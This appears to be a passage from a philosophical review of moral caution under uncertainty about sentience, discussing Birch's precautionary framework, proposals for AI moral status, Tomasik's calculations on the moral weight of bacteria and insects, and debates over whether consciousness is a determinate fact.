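Birch defends precautions by arguing that the two possible mistakes about sentience are not equally bad. People who treat a sentient being as if it felt nothing tend to do it terrible harm. Treating an insentient being as sentient can waste time and money, but he thinks this harm is often less serious and easier to control. His opening example is Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Her clinicians presumed she was unconscious. She later described how painful and frightening the suction through her mouth was, and said nobody had told her about her feeding tube.

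Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that we can't tell which mistake tends to do more harm without knowing how often each one happens and how bad it is, which depends on the science in dispute. If many worm species each have a 5% chance of being sentient, anaesthetising all of them will be unnecessary for about 19 out of 20. To justify the precaution, ignoring a sentient worm therefore has to be about 20 times worse than anaesthetising an insentient one.

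Even knowing that an animal is sentient doesn't settle how bad it would be to harm it. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants, and the question is which choice is the cautious one.

Caution can also be a reason against restrictions. Someone who most wants to avoid hurting fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence of pain, while someone who most wants to protect the people who catch, sell and eat fish will wait for strong evidence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong connect the second attitude with John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and did not want speculative harms to count. They see no reason why caution about harm should always take priority over caution about restricting liberty.

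Birch's second principle is a partial answer, because it only requires people to consider precautions, which takes little effort. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that he would agree with them in many real cases. But then the manager can't decide whether to buy the anaesthetic just by knowing that one mistake is worse than the other. The decision depends on what is proportionate, and they think Birch says too little about how to judge that.

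Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, writes that people in charge have repeatedly ignored serious risks because they were too sure that a being felt nothing. This record deserves some weight, but it is bound to be one-sided. Bainbridge recovered and could tell people that they had been wrong about her, but nobody will ever find out that a crab felt nothing, so the opposite mistake could be common without anyone discovering it.

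The journal *Animal Sentience* published the précis and lists 21 commentaries on it from 2026, but no reply from Birch. In one of them, *The varieties of precaution*, Żuradzki calls the framework a major contribution but asks Birch to justify its priority on avoiding under-attribution in a way that accounts for differences between domains. He also asks Birch to distinguish between forms of risk aversion that lead to different policies. For example, someone who most fears causing a moral catastrophe might spend money on worms in case they suffer, while someone who most fears wasting the money would spend it on chickens.

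Taking one domain at a time seems to help. Stunning a crab before boiling it costs little, and the evidence that crabs are sentient is fairly strong, so overlooking their sentience is probably the worse mistake. The evidence for worms is much weaker, and we have little idea how bad their suffering would be. Part of Birch's argument still applies to worms, namely that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. Giving worms an anaesthetic they don't need is easier to correct than withholding one they do need, because the laboratory will notice the unnecessary expense but the worms can't complain.

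### Proposals for artificial systems

Some people think that, for AI, wrongly attributing sentience is the greater danger. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose presuming that AI systems are not conscious and putting human interests first in any conflict. They worry that operators might hesitate to shut down a malfunctioning system in an emergency because campaigners call this a violation of its rights. Companies might also blame accidents on AI systems that have been granted legal personhood. These harms would be significant and hard to control.

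Overturning the presumption would take predominant agreement among the relevant scientists and a formal legal process. In practice this is an extremely high threshold, so a rise in probability from 5% to 13.6% would change nothing. Even a conscious AI system would not automatically get the same rights as an animal, and people could still switch it off.

Zhou and colleagues compare their presumption to the presumption of innocence. But the presumption of innocence protects the defendant, who would suffer most from a mistaken conviction, while theirs removes protection from the being that might suffer. Their default position is that researchers needn't worry about harming AI systems on grounds of consciousness. That doesn't follow from putting humans first, because researchers could do so and still take precautions that don't set back human interests.

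Mikeda combines thresholds with gradual change. She assesses an AI system for five things: consciousness, good and bad feelings, awareness of its own thinking, a sense of itself over time, and agency. Each has three thresholds of evidence, and crossing one brings new duties. For good and bad feelings, the first duty is to avoid triggering aversive signals for no reason, the second is to monitor the system's welfare, and the third is to promote it. Between thresholds, stronger evidence gives the system's welfare more weight. In the worm example, this would leave some jumps but smooth the changes between them.

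Mikeda offers two ways to combine the five assessments. The first requires some evidence of consciousness before anything else matters. The second just counts how many thresholds a system has crossed. The companion chatbot Replika reaches the lowest stage of protection under the second method, largely because it keeps memories between conversations. She accepts that a proper formula for weighing the five assessments would need much more work.

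McClelland would rather avoid the need to protect such systems. Others have proposed that developers not create AI when they are uncertain whether it would be conscious. McClelland objects that people can't even agree on when they are uncertain, since some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others don't. He proposes instead that developers avoid creating AI with valenced states. Under this rule, only new evidence about valence matters, not new evidence about consciousness.

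He rejects a rule that would protect every AI system with valenced states, because it might cover a very large number of machines that are not conscious. But his own rule would forbid building those same machines. He acknowledges that the ban could have a downside if advanced AI turns out to need valenced states, and thinks it is up to critics to show that it does.

### Which rules reach very simple systems

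| Rule | The worms at 5%, 13.6% and 5.9% | Bacteria | Small learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected weight | Count a little throughout | Count slightly if the probability is above zero | Count slightly if the probability is above zero |
| 10% threshold | Out, in, out | Out for most people | Out for most people |
| 0.1% threshold | In throughout | In only for people who put the probability that high | In only for people who put the probability that high |
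| Five of eight criteria | Out throughout | Out | Not designed for them |
| Birch's categories | Probably an investigation priority throughout | Neither category | Not candidates on the strength of built-in markers |
| Mikeda's thresholds | Not covered | Not covered | Perhaps the lowest level of duties |
| McClelland's avoidance rule | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden if their rewards count as valenced states |
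| Zhou and colleagues' presumption | Not covered | Not covered | No duties based on consciousness |

The rules differ most over small programs. Birch would treat an AI system as a sentience candidate if it had learned by itself to recreate something like a global workspace, but not a toy robot whose designer had built one in. Mikeda's counting method might give a small program that plans its moves the lowest level of protection, which mainly means documenting its design and avoiding gratuitous harm. Her other method would give the program no protection without some evidence of consciousness.

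McClelland's rule could have the most drastic effect. If a reward signal is enough for a valenced state, students would have to stop writing the simplest reinforcement-learning programs. If valence requires a body or something like emotion, the rule wouldn't restrict those programs. McClelland doesn't choose between theories of valence, so his rule can't yet be applied to these programs.

Expected weight is the only rule in the table that gives some concern to every system with any chance of being sentient. Under this rule, a person who thinks a bacterium has a one in a million chance of being sentient must give it a millionth of the concern they would give it if it were certainly sentient. That is almost nothing for a single bacterium, so the rule's practical effect depends on whether to multiply that amount by the number of bacteria.

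## When the systems are unlikely to be sentient but enormously many

Tomasik multiplied the expected moral weight of a bacterium by the number of bacteria and got a total larger than humanity's. He gave bacteria a one in 100 million chance of being sentient (10⁻⁸). If they are sentient, he gave a one in 100 chance that each should count at least a hundredth as much as a large animal. Multiplying these (10⁻⁸ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²) gives each bacterium 10⁻¹², or a trillionth, of a human's weight. There are about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria, so together they count as much as about 5 × 10¹⁸ humans.

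His 10¹⁸ insects, at 0.02 of a human each, count as much as 2 × 10¹⁶ humans. About 10¹⁰ humans are alive, so insects together count two million times as much as humanity, and bacteria count 500 million times as much.

Tomasik presented this as a puzzle. He could accept the result, or he could declare that bacteria don't count even slightly, which seemed arbitrary.

### How much depends on a guess

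Tomasik chose 10⁻⁸ because he didn't think he could reasonably go lower, not because anyone had measured it. A lower number would change the total enormously if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

| Credence that bacteria are sentient | Total in human equivalents | Compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 500 million times as much |
| 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 50,000 times as much |
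| 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 times as much |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | One two-thousandth as much |

People at the top and bottom of this table would both say that bacteria almost certainly feel nothing. No experiment can yet show whose probability is more accurate, because findings about how bacteria work have likelihood ratios close to one. Even if each finding multiplied the odds by 0.1, like the strongest evidence against consciousness in the Digital Consciousness Model, it would take eight independent findings to get from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶.

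The number of bacteria is uncertain too, but this matters less. Bacteria deep underground or under the seabed may divide only once every 1,000 to 2,000 years (the researchers admit this estimate looks strange), whereas those near the ocean surface divide every 6 to 25 days. If such slow cells hardly count, we could include only the bacteria in soil and open water. That removes more than 90% of the bacteria, but the rest still come to about 4 × 10¹⁷ human equivalents, well above the total for insects.

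The insect total is much less sensitive to guesses. Someone who gives insects a 1% chance of being sentient and a thousandth of a human's weight still gets a total equivalent to 10¹³ humans, a thousand times the human population. To keep insects from outweighing humanity, she would have to discount each one to less than a hundred-millionth of a human.

### The rebugnant conclusion and Pascal's bugging

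Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, asks what utilitarians should make of such sums. He assumes classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and least pain in total. (He thinks most people should follow a more mixed morality in practice.)

The title is a pun on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". A population of two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seems better than one of a million people with a million units each, since it has twice as many people and they are almost as happy. Each time the population doubles again and everyone loses another unit, the result looks like an improvement, but the sequence ends with an unimaginably large population whose members have one unit each. Many people find it repugnant to call that population the best.

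Sebo replaces the last population with ants. The rebugnant conclusion is that if we had to choose between creating a few very happy humans and a vast number of slightly happy ants, we should create the ants if they would have more pleasure in total, other things being equal. This assumes that ants are sentient, so doubts about their sentience are no objection to it.

Pascal's bugging is the problem that even if each microbe has only a tiny chance of having a tiny amount of welfare, enough microbes together have more expected welfare than all humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Pascal's mugging" raises the same problem with money. A mugger asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You don't trust him, so you refuse. He then promises more and more. If the promised sum grows faster than your trust shrinks, the expected value of paying eventually becomes positive.

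Bacteria are probably similar enough that either most of them are sentient or none are. A one in 100 million chance that bacteria are sentient therefore does not mean that one bacterium in 100 million is. Someone who devoted her life to helping bacteria would almost certainly help no sentient being, however many bacteria there are.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in principle. They could avoid the rebugnant one by denying that human and ant welfare are comparable, that total welfare is what matters, or that we must bring about the best outcome. He thinks accepting the conclusion is better than giving up these claims. He also says we should expect the conclusion to seem implausible even if it is true, since people are self-interested, biased towards their own species and the status quo, and bad at responding to large numbers.

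In practice, he would still put humans first for now. People know how to improve human lives but know little about how to make insects' lives good, especially in species that have hundreds of young, most of which soon die. What happens to humanity will also affect how many sentient beings exist in the distant future and how well they live, so helping people today may eventually do more for small creatures than trying to help them directly. Nobody knows whether a typical insect's life contains more pleasure than pain, so we can't say whether having more insects would be good or bad.

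It is even harder to know what would help bacteria. Tomasik suggests that using deodorant may increase the number of bacterial deaths, because the food in sweat goes down the drain and feeds other bacteria, which die later. He favours cremation over burial because it prevents many bacteria from existing, which is good only if their lives are bad.

Sebo's practical reasons could stop applying as people learn more. We could ignore microbes if we had no knowledge of their welfare and no power over it, but he points out that having very little of either may not be enough to justify ignoring them. He expects the best future population to consist mainly of beings unlike us, either far more and smaller or far fewer and larger. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his near-term advice mild by comparison. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they say, the world is full of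 atrocities, and telling people just to prioritise themselves somewhat less isn't entirely frank.

### The two-envelopes problem

Tomasik came to think that sums like his also involve an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose a woman gives equal credence to two moral views. On one, an insect's pain matters as much as a human's, and on the other it matters a thousandth as much. If she sets the value of a human's pain at 1, an insect's is worth either 1 or 1/1000, which averages about 1/2. If she instead sets the value of an insect's pain at 1, a human's is worth either 1 or 1,000, which averages about 500, so an insect's is worth about 1/500 of a human's. Changing the unit lowers the insect's weight by a factor of about 250, even though her beliefs are the same.

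Say she can spare either one human or 100 insects from pain. In human units, the insects count as much as about 50 humans, so she should help the insects. In insect units, the human counts as much as about 500 insects, so she should help the human.

A similar puzzle about money is well known, and Hoffmann (2022) counts at least 150 papers on it in *Rationality applied*. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and you pick one at random. The other must contain either half or twice as much as yours, which averages 1.25 times yours, so it seems you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

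If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping either gains or loses you $10, so on average you gain nothing. The argument for swapping goes wrong because "the amount in my envelope" means $20 when you lose and $10 when you gain.

In *Two-Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, also on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that we can resolve factual uncertainty about animals in a similar way. Suppose the woman cares only about how many neurons fire per second in certain pleasure centres, and scientists have measured this in humans but not in insects. She can then average the possible values for insects on a single scale, like dollars.

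Two moral views don't share a scale, and neither determines how its numbers compare with the other's. The view that humans matter more than insects implies the same choices whether it assigns 1 to a human and 1/1000 to an insect, or 1,000 to a human and 1 to an insect. But the second pair of numbers is a thousand times larger, so using it makes this view dominate when the two views are averaged.

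The choice of unit affects the bacteria too. Tomasik assigned a 1% probability to a sentient bacterium having a hundredth of the moral weight of a large animal. If the other 99% goes to a weight of 10⁻¹⁵, the bacteria still total 5 × 10¹⁸ human equivalents when the human is the unit, but only about 5 × 10⁷, less than 1% of humanity, when the bacterium is.

*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that the human is the right unit for moral weights because we understand the value of welfare through our own experience. Finding out that a human brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion doesn't make anyone's pain matter less. The value of human pain therefore stays fixed, and the open factual question is how closely an insect's experience resembles ours. An insect would also be a bad unit because its weight might be zero, and dividing by zero is undefined.

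Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, uses a similar argument to defend Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much different farmed animals can feel. The estimates assign humans a value of 1 under every theory of how brains and behaviour relate to feeling. He says that learning how much chickens suffer compared with humans shouldn't make your migraine feel any better or worse.

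This answer is convincing when the uncertainty is about how much an animal feels, and in those cases large numbers can still dominate. It doesn't settle Kagan's claim that equal suffering counts for more in a being of higher status, because that is a moral claim. It also works less well for the simplest systems. If Tomasik is right that whether a bacterium is conscious depends partly on what we choose to care about, there may be no fact about how much it feels compared with us. Shiller himself urges caution about very distant species, and wouldn't simply extend the method to non-biological systems.

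Another proposal gives every moral view the same range by scoring its worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1. In the choice between one human and 100 insects, sparing the insects then scores 0.54 on average and sparing the human scores 0.46. Tomasik rejects this as a general rule because it can favour selfishness. Someone unsure whether only her own welfare matters or all animals' welfare does could bring her own close to its maximum much more easily than theirs. The rule also fails for any theory that has no best or worst outcome.

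He prefers the model of a moral parliament, in which delegates for the views a person takes seriously bargain over how to use her resources. If half her credence supports treating insects as equals, half her donations might go to insects, however many there are. This works well for donations because she can divide them. The model is less clear about a single choice between the human and the insects, because it doesn't specify how many insects would outweigh the human.

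### Keeping large numbers from dominating

Tomasik deals with bacteria mainly by applying his view that sentience comes in degrees. Plants get a tiny weight, and bacteria a much smaller one, instead of a small chance of a large weight. He would probably let vast numbers of bacteria be born and die to spare a single mosquito the same fate. Plants may count for even less than they otherwise would because they respond so slowly. (He avoids seed sprouts, since eating them kills more plants per kilogram than eating larger vegetables, but he has no preference between the two anyway.)

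This works only if the weights drop very steeply. For all the world's bacteria to matter less than humanity, each must have less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ of a human's moral weight. Tomasik also cares more about an insect than about an insect-sized blob of bacteria, although he thinks bacteria may do more with what they have and each is a separate agent. He calls this stance "subtle and non-obvious" and says his intuitions might change. The weakness of the approach is that people can choose weights that give the answer they already wanted. Choosing the weights by comparing individual creatures before looking up how many there are would be more convincing.

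We could instead ignore probabilities below some level, such as one in ten million. Sebo describes this as giving up the "fanaticism" of standard decision theory, which counts every possibility, however improbable. The cutoff would exclude bacteria at Tomasik's credence but keep insects. But it is arbitrary and has bizarre effects. If a finding raised the credence in bacterial sentience to just above one in ten million, bacteria would go from counting for nothing to outweighing humanity by a factor of five billion.

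A rule of ignoring very small probabilities would be dangerous if applied to each risk separately. An airline could ignore a one in 20 million risk of a crash on each flight, even though it should expect about five crashes over 100 million flights. Defenders of the rule can reply that the risks from separate flights add up to a near certainty of at least one crash, whereas the probability that bacteria are sentient stays tiny however many bacteria there are.

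Another approach limits how much small interests can add up. Magnus Vinding's *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* mentions the view that no amount of "micro-discomfort" in bacteria or electrons could be worse than one case of extreme suffering. This stops the numbers from dominating, whatever our credence that such things are sentient. But we can run Parfit's steps with pain instead of pleasure, starting with one being in agony, then making the pain slightly milder at each step and multiplying the number of victims by a thousand. Each step seems to make things worse. To deny that the mild discomfort at the end is worse than the agony, we have to say that at some step a barely noticeable difference in pain outweighs any difference in numbers. The limit also doesn't help with insects if their pain can be extreme.

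### Vinding's case for a low credence

Vinding mainly argues that suffering in cells or fundamental physics is improbable, though he accepts that nobody can rule it out. Some people have genetic conditions that seem to leave them without any pain or suffering, although their brains are full of particles, living cells and information processing. So these things don't seem to be enough for suffering on their own. Anyone who feels fine at the moment is evidence for the same conclusion.

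One could object that such brains contain suffering that their owners can't access. Vinding replies that the experiences they can access also depend on particles and cells, yet contain no suffering. This is a good argument against the view that every cell's suffering becomes part of the whole person's experience. It is weaker against the view that each cell has its own separate experience, because nobody would expect a person to notice the cells' experiences.

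He also points out that animal suffering depends on particular genes and complicated brain structures. We don't suspect bacteria of wanting to attend a Taylor Swift concert, because we know how much such a wish requires. He thinks that learning more about suffering should lower our credence in bacterial suffering for a similar reason, though by less, since suffering is a much broader kind of experience. That seems right, but suffering may not require the same things in other systems as it does in animals.

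These are good reasons to lower a credence by a factor of ten or perhaps a thousand. But with Tomasik's other numbers, someone who starts with a credence of 10⁻⁸ would have to lower it by a factor of about 500 million before bacteria mattered less than humanity. That much confidence seems hard to justify, so a low credence probably has to be combined with one of the other approaches.

Vinding also proposes counter-wagers. Raising concern for bacteria might distract people from worse suffering or make them dismiss everyone who works on suffering as crazy. If even a small chance of suffering in bacteria matters because so much is at stake, then so does a small chance that worrying about it will cause more extreme suffering in future. This weakens the case for acting on bacteria's behalf, but it also requires comparing two very uncertain estimates instead of relying on one.

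### Accepting the result or rejecting a premise

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that humans might lose their priority. They estimate that there are 10¹⁹ insects. If concern for a being should be proportional to its capacity for good and bad experiences, and each insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity, then insects' interests together outweigh ours by a factor of about a thousand. Many utilitarians accept something like the moral premise, and the scientific one is not unreasonable.

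They apply similar numbers to Birch's proposal that citizens' panels judge precautions. Suppose each species had representatives in proportion to its probability of sentience, its degree of sentience and its population. If insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, they would get about 100 representatives for every human one. This panel might agree to demolish London to prevent the insect deaths there, which an ordinary panel would never do.

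If humans deserve priority because our minds are more sophisticated, future AI systems might deserve priority over us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to avoid this conclusion by claiming that the only threshold that matters is just below humans.

Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can reject a premise for that reason. The two authors agree that the premises imply the conclusion. One is tempted to think that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, but the other would rather replace or qualify the principles.

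People can reasonably reject a premise of a moral argument if they are more confident that its conclusion is false than that its premises are all true, just as they would doubt a tape measure that showed a door to be 40 metres high. This is easy to justify for bacteria, because the argument needs a probability of sentience that nobody can defend to within a factor of a million. It is harder for insects, whose total stays above humanity's for a wide range of estimates. To avoid that conclusion, most people would have to give up a moral premise, such as the one about adding up interests.

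People might reject the premise that different individuals' interests add up only because the conclusion is inconvenient. One can check whether they also reject it when it favours them. Someone who says that the interests of different ants don't add up should not argue for saving ten people rather than one because ten lives are worth more. She could instead hold that only very small interests don't add up, but she would have to apply that rule to mild human headaches as well.

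The conclusion might not seem absurd to someone with nothing to lose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a visitor from space who knows our science and our range of ethical views, and they doubt that this visitor would put humans first as we do. If only humans find it obvious that humans come first, that is weak evidence that they do. But many people also dislike Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which involves only humans, so bias against insects can't fully explain their unease about adding up small amounts of welfare.

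Even a good reason to reject the conclusion may not justify ignoring insects. Someone can reasonably deny that ten million ants matter more than their neighbour and still have no excuse for pouring boiling water on an ant colony for fun.

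## Disagreements that evidence about sentience cannot settle

Tomasik suspects that there may be no fact about how much a bacterium feels. If he is right, research on sentience can settle less than most people hope. Suppose Maya and Leo both know every chemical reaction involved in how a bacterium swims. Maya says it feels something very faint, and Leo says it feels nothing. If there is a fact about this, one of them is wrong, and better science might show which. If there isn't, they disagree only about which processes to call feeling and which to care about, and no further discovery about the bacterium would settle that.

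### Is there a fact to find?

Physicalists think that consciousness is entirely physical, but they disagree about how anyone could know whether a bacterium has it. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes two camps, using labels from Chalmers. Type-A physicalists think that "conscious" is a label for some of the things brains do, much as "alive" is a label for things like growing and reproducing. Someone who knew everything a system did would only have to decide whether the label fits. Type-B physicalists think that consciousness is a real property that is identical to some physical process, and that people have to discover which process by observation. Tomasik took the type-B view for granted until 2009 and has since adopted the type-A view.

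His comparison of "conscious" with "table", which he also makes in *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness* on Reducing Suffering, is a type-A argument. Another of his essays on that site quotes Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley, who call consciousness a "cluster concept", meaning a word for a loose collection of features with no agreed list of which ones are required. Most people agree that humans have emotions and viruses don't, but they disagree about insects, fish and unborn infants. Sloman and Chrisley say this disagreement isn't empirical, because the two sides can't agree on what new evidence would settle it.

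Tomasik lists 13 features that different people treat as crucial, starting with grammatical language and ending with existing at all. A bacterium has the last four, since it reacts to harm, is alive, processes information and exists. Maya and Leo can agree on that and still disagree about whether any of the four matters. Tomasik called this kind of dispute mostly ethical in his 2016 note on Reducing Suffering. Anthis (2022) takes a similar view in *Consciousness Semanticism*, defending an eliminativist theory on which consciousness as philosophers usually describe it doesn't exist. *No Ghost in the Machine* supports a related view but calls it frustrating, because it casts doubt on the hope of discovering which things are truly conscious.

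Many people find this hard to accept because their own pain doesn't seem to depend on anyone's choice of words. Tomasik replies that the thing in your kitchen with legs and plates on it is certainly a table, even though "table" has no exact boundary and some cases are unclear.

Feeling may not have borderline cases the way baldness does. A man can be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but it is much harder to picture a state that is neither clearly a feeling nor clearly not one, because a very faint pain still seems to be a pain. If there are no borderline feelings, there must be a sharp line somewhere, even if nobody ever finds it. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes partial gradualism, on which whether a system is minimally sentient has a yes-or-no answer and only sentience above that minimum comes in degrees, from complete gradualism, on which even the minimal cases have no yes-or-no answer.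 He expects scientists to replace our present words with finer ones, as happened with "life". It seems too early to say whether that would settle whether bacteria are sentient or just make people stop asking.

Type-B physicalists propose that scientists start with people, who can say what they feel, and look for a brain process that always accompanies experience. If they find one, the best explanation may be that the process and the experience are the same thing, and they can then look for that process in other systems. If it turned out that only neurons carry out the process, Maya would be wrong. *Principia Qualia* argues that formal research on consciousness and valence is tractable and urgent.

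In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch treats whether animals feel anything as a real question, but argues that it may have no answer if type-B physicalism is true. In every conscious human, the detailed activity of mammalian neurons occurs together with the more general function that this activity performs. Human experiments therefore can't tell us which of the two is consciousness, and there may be no fact about which one the word "consciousness" refers to. That would leave the moral status of birds, octopuses and insects indeterminate. Bacteria may be an easier case, because they lack mammalian neurons and probably lack the general function too.

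If Maya and Leo's disagreement is ethical, it isn't necessarily just a matter of taste. If there are moral facts, Maya or Leo may be mistaken about them. Better empirical evidence won't show which of them is, so they will need arguments.

### A conversation between two physicalists

Tomasik discussed these questions with Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was investigating which beings deserve moral concern. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), they agreed that consciousness is physical and depends on what a system does. They also expected no sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, just as no sharp line separates software that counts as face recognition from software that doesn't.

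Muehlhauser and Tomasik disagree about whether a system can have no consciousness at all. Muehlhauser thinks a system has none unless certain features interact in the right way. Tomasik thinks each feature brings a system a little closer to the centre of the concept of consciousness, and that nothing is infinitely far from it. On his view, a human might fit "conscious" 99% and an electron 0.01%, just as a turtle might fit "mammal" 0.1%. If moral weight follows this fit, everything has some moral weight.

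In reply, Muehlhauser suggested that Tomasik's view amounts to "pan-everythingism about everything", and gave the example of contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine. Nobody would tell an admirer of these buildings that sea slugs are Ukrainian brutalist architecture "at least a little bit", and that he should therefore be slightly fond of sea slugs.

Tomasik accepts that people ignore such faint resemblances in ordinary speech, but he thinks they matter for an agent trying to maximize something. An agent that wants as many tables as possible has to decide whether an electron counts as a table to some minute degree, because the universe contains about 10⁸⁰ electrons. He doesn't want electrons to dominate his own decisions, so he limits their influence by giving weight to other moral theories.

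Muehlhauser seems right that a faint resemblance between two things is not, by itself, a reason to care about both. Tomasik can accept this, since he thinks people can care about whatever they choose. But Muehlhauser can't say he has discovered where moral weight drops to zero, because he also thinks that consciousness has no sharp boundary. In practice, the two could end up caring about the same things if Tomasik's weights fall steeply enough and he treats the smallest ones as zero.

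Evidence would still affect Muehlhauser and Tomasik differently. Muehlhauser said he would need to understand better how an insect's brain works before he knew whether his concern extended to insects, so a discovery could lead him to start caring about them. Tomasik already has some concern for insects, so the same discovery could only change how much he cares. In Open Philanthropy's 2017 report on consciousness, Muehlhauser judged insects unlikely to be conscious but called his probabilities "made-up". Using probabilities makes sense for someone with his outlook, because he can be unsure both what happens in an insect's brain and what he would care about if he knew.

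### Learning how a system works

Even if there is no hidden fact about feeling, people still care about systems partly because of ordinary facts about what they do. Tomasik illustrates this with a made-up formula for how conscious something strikes us, which adds 2 points for being human, 1.5 for having desires, 1 for intelligence, 0.7 for having eyes, 0.5 for being able to scream and 0.3 for reinforcement learning. A person with all six gets 6 points.

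Suppose someone who uses this formula believes that nematodes learn from rewards and want food enough to cross a dangerous surface for it, so she gives them 1.8 points. She then reads that hunger only dampens the neuron that detects the danger, decides that this isn't a desire, and lowers their score to 0.3. The finding has changed her concern, even though she never assumed there was a further fact about whether the worms felt anything.

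Bayes' rule still works for the ordinary facts. She can have a 30% credence that worms compare two options before choosing, and raise or lower it as results come in. But once she knows everything a worm does, she can't sensibly have a further credence that it feels something.

She could also change the formula. If she stops giving points for eyes, every animal with eyes loses 0.7, although she has learned nothing new about any of them. That is a change in values, and she needs an argument for it.

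Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, goes further and proposes calling a process conscious to whatever degree we feel moral concern about it. This definition is consistent, but most people who say that we should care about insects because they are conscious mean to give a reason, and under this definition they would only be repeating themselves. Someone who accepts it has to defend her concern by pointing to particular things that insects do.

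Some changes in concern are plainly improvements. A person may feel sick watching a surgeon cut into a body and then learn that it is a corpse. He may feel only disgust at cockroaches and then learn that their brains are among the most sophisticated of any insect. In both cases he was reacting to appearances that he doesn't think matter, so the new information corrects his reaction by his own standards.

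Other changes only look like improvements. People often stop caring about a simple creature when they learn that its behaviour is "just chemistry". Tomasik imagines describing your brain's activity to a man in the street in full physical detail, without using words like "feeling" or "awareness". The man would probably conclude that you were an automaton. We run on chemical reactions too, so they are no reason to care less about a bacterium. A better reason would be that the bacterium can't do something we care about in ourselves, such as compare options or remember an injury.

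Godfrey-Smith describes how facts can put pressure on values through what he calls parity. If someone protects crabs because crabs weigh one harm against another, and then learns that bees do this too, she has to protect bees, find a relevant difference or stop giving that reason for protecting crabs. He admits that this leaves people a lot of freedom, because they disagree about which similarities matter.

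Tomasik and Muehlhauser considered a more ambitious test. If they agreed on a way to improve their values, such as learning many more true facts, they could carry out part of it and see which way their intuitions moved. They thought this might provide a small amount of evidence. The test seems reasonable, but a long course in biology might also shift their intuitions just by getting them used to seeing dead worms. If their intuitions moved apart, they would learn something about themselves but be no closer to agreement.

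### When sentience is not the test

Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings as much like humans as possible but with no experience at all. He would save the human. He then asks whether to save one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies, and people's intuitions differ widely. No finding about consciousness could settle this disagreement, because who is conscious is already specified in the thought experiment.

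Chalmers is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but says that in practice he would kill a chicken to save zombies. He thinks it would be reasonable to save a thousand zombies rather than one chicken if there were even a one in a thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken. That chance is a credence in a moral claim, so changing it would take an argument about what matters.

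Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a surprising theory of consciousness could also overturn the moral principle linking consciousness to moral status. If everything is conscious but some things have no moral status, consciousness is not enough for moral status. And if nothing is conscious in the relevant sense but some things do have moral status, consciousness isn't necessary for it.

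### Being alive

Biocentrists think that being alive is enough for moral standing. The physician and theologian Albert Schweitzer called his version reverence for life. He thought that every living thing has a will to live like his own, and that a decent person would stop to lift a stranded worm off a wet road. While working in Africa, he was glad of new drugs for sleeping sickness, but when he saw the single-celled parasites under his microscope, he reflected that he had to sacrifice their lives to save others.

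Paul Taylor gave a more systematic account in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He argued that every organism has a good of its own, because its activities aim at its survival and reproduction, so things can go well or badly for it even if it feels nothing. He thought all organisms have equal inherent worth, but that people may kill dangerous ones in self-defence.

On the view that all living things have moral standing, bacteria and plants already have it, and a failed search for sentience in them would not reduce it. If plants turned out to feel pain, people would have discovered another way of harming them, but the plants' worth would not increase. A small program has no standing as long as it is not alive, however well it learns. Taylor thought a machine's goals belong to the people who built it. A program that maintained and reproduced itself for its own ends would be a harder case.

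Evidence about life can change a biocentrist's mind. In 1998 Olavi Kajander and Neva Çiftçioğlu reported finding extremely small bacteria in human kidney stones. Ten years later, Jan Martel and John Ding-E Young showed that lifeless particles of calcium carbonate could account for such "nanobacteria". After that, a biocentrist who had begun to care about nanobacteria should have stopped.

The boundary of life is also unclear. Viruses have genes and evolve but have no cells or metabolism of their own. Tomasik says that if he valued life for its own sake, he would probably end up giving all matter some value, because even rocks absorb energy and break into smaller rocks. Biocentrists therefore have the same problem as Maya and Leo, but with the word "life".

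Sentientists reply that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Singer argues that if a being can't suffer or enjoy anything, "there is nothing to be taken into account" (quoted in Lamey 2016). A car engine also does badly without oil, but we have no duty to the engine to provide it. Taylor can answer that the oil serves the driver's purposes, whereas a bacterium's food serves its own. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much if neither the engine nor the bacterium feels anything.

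### Having goals

Other views tie moral status to wanting things or pursuing goals. DeGrazia assumes that a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, and asks whether a being could have interests without having pleasant or unpleasant experiences. If desires are enough for interests, and desires don't require feeling, some systems that feel nothing may have moral status. Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that each can occur without the other.

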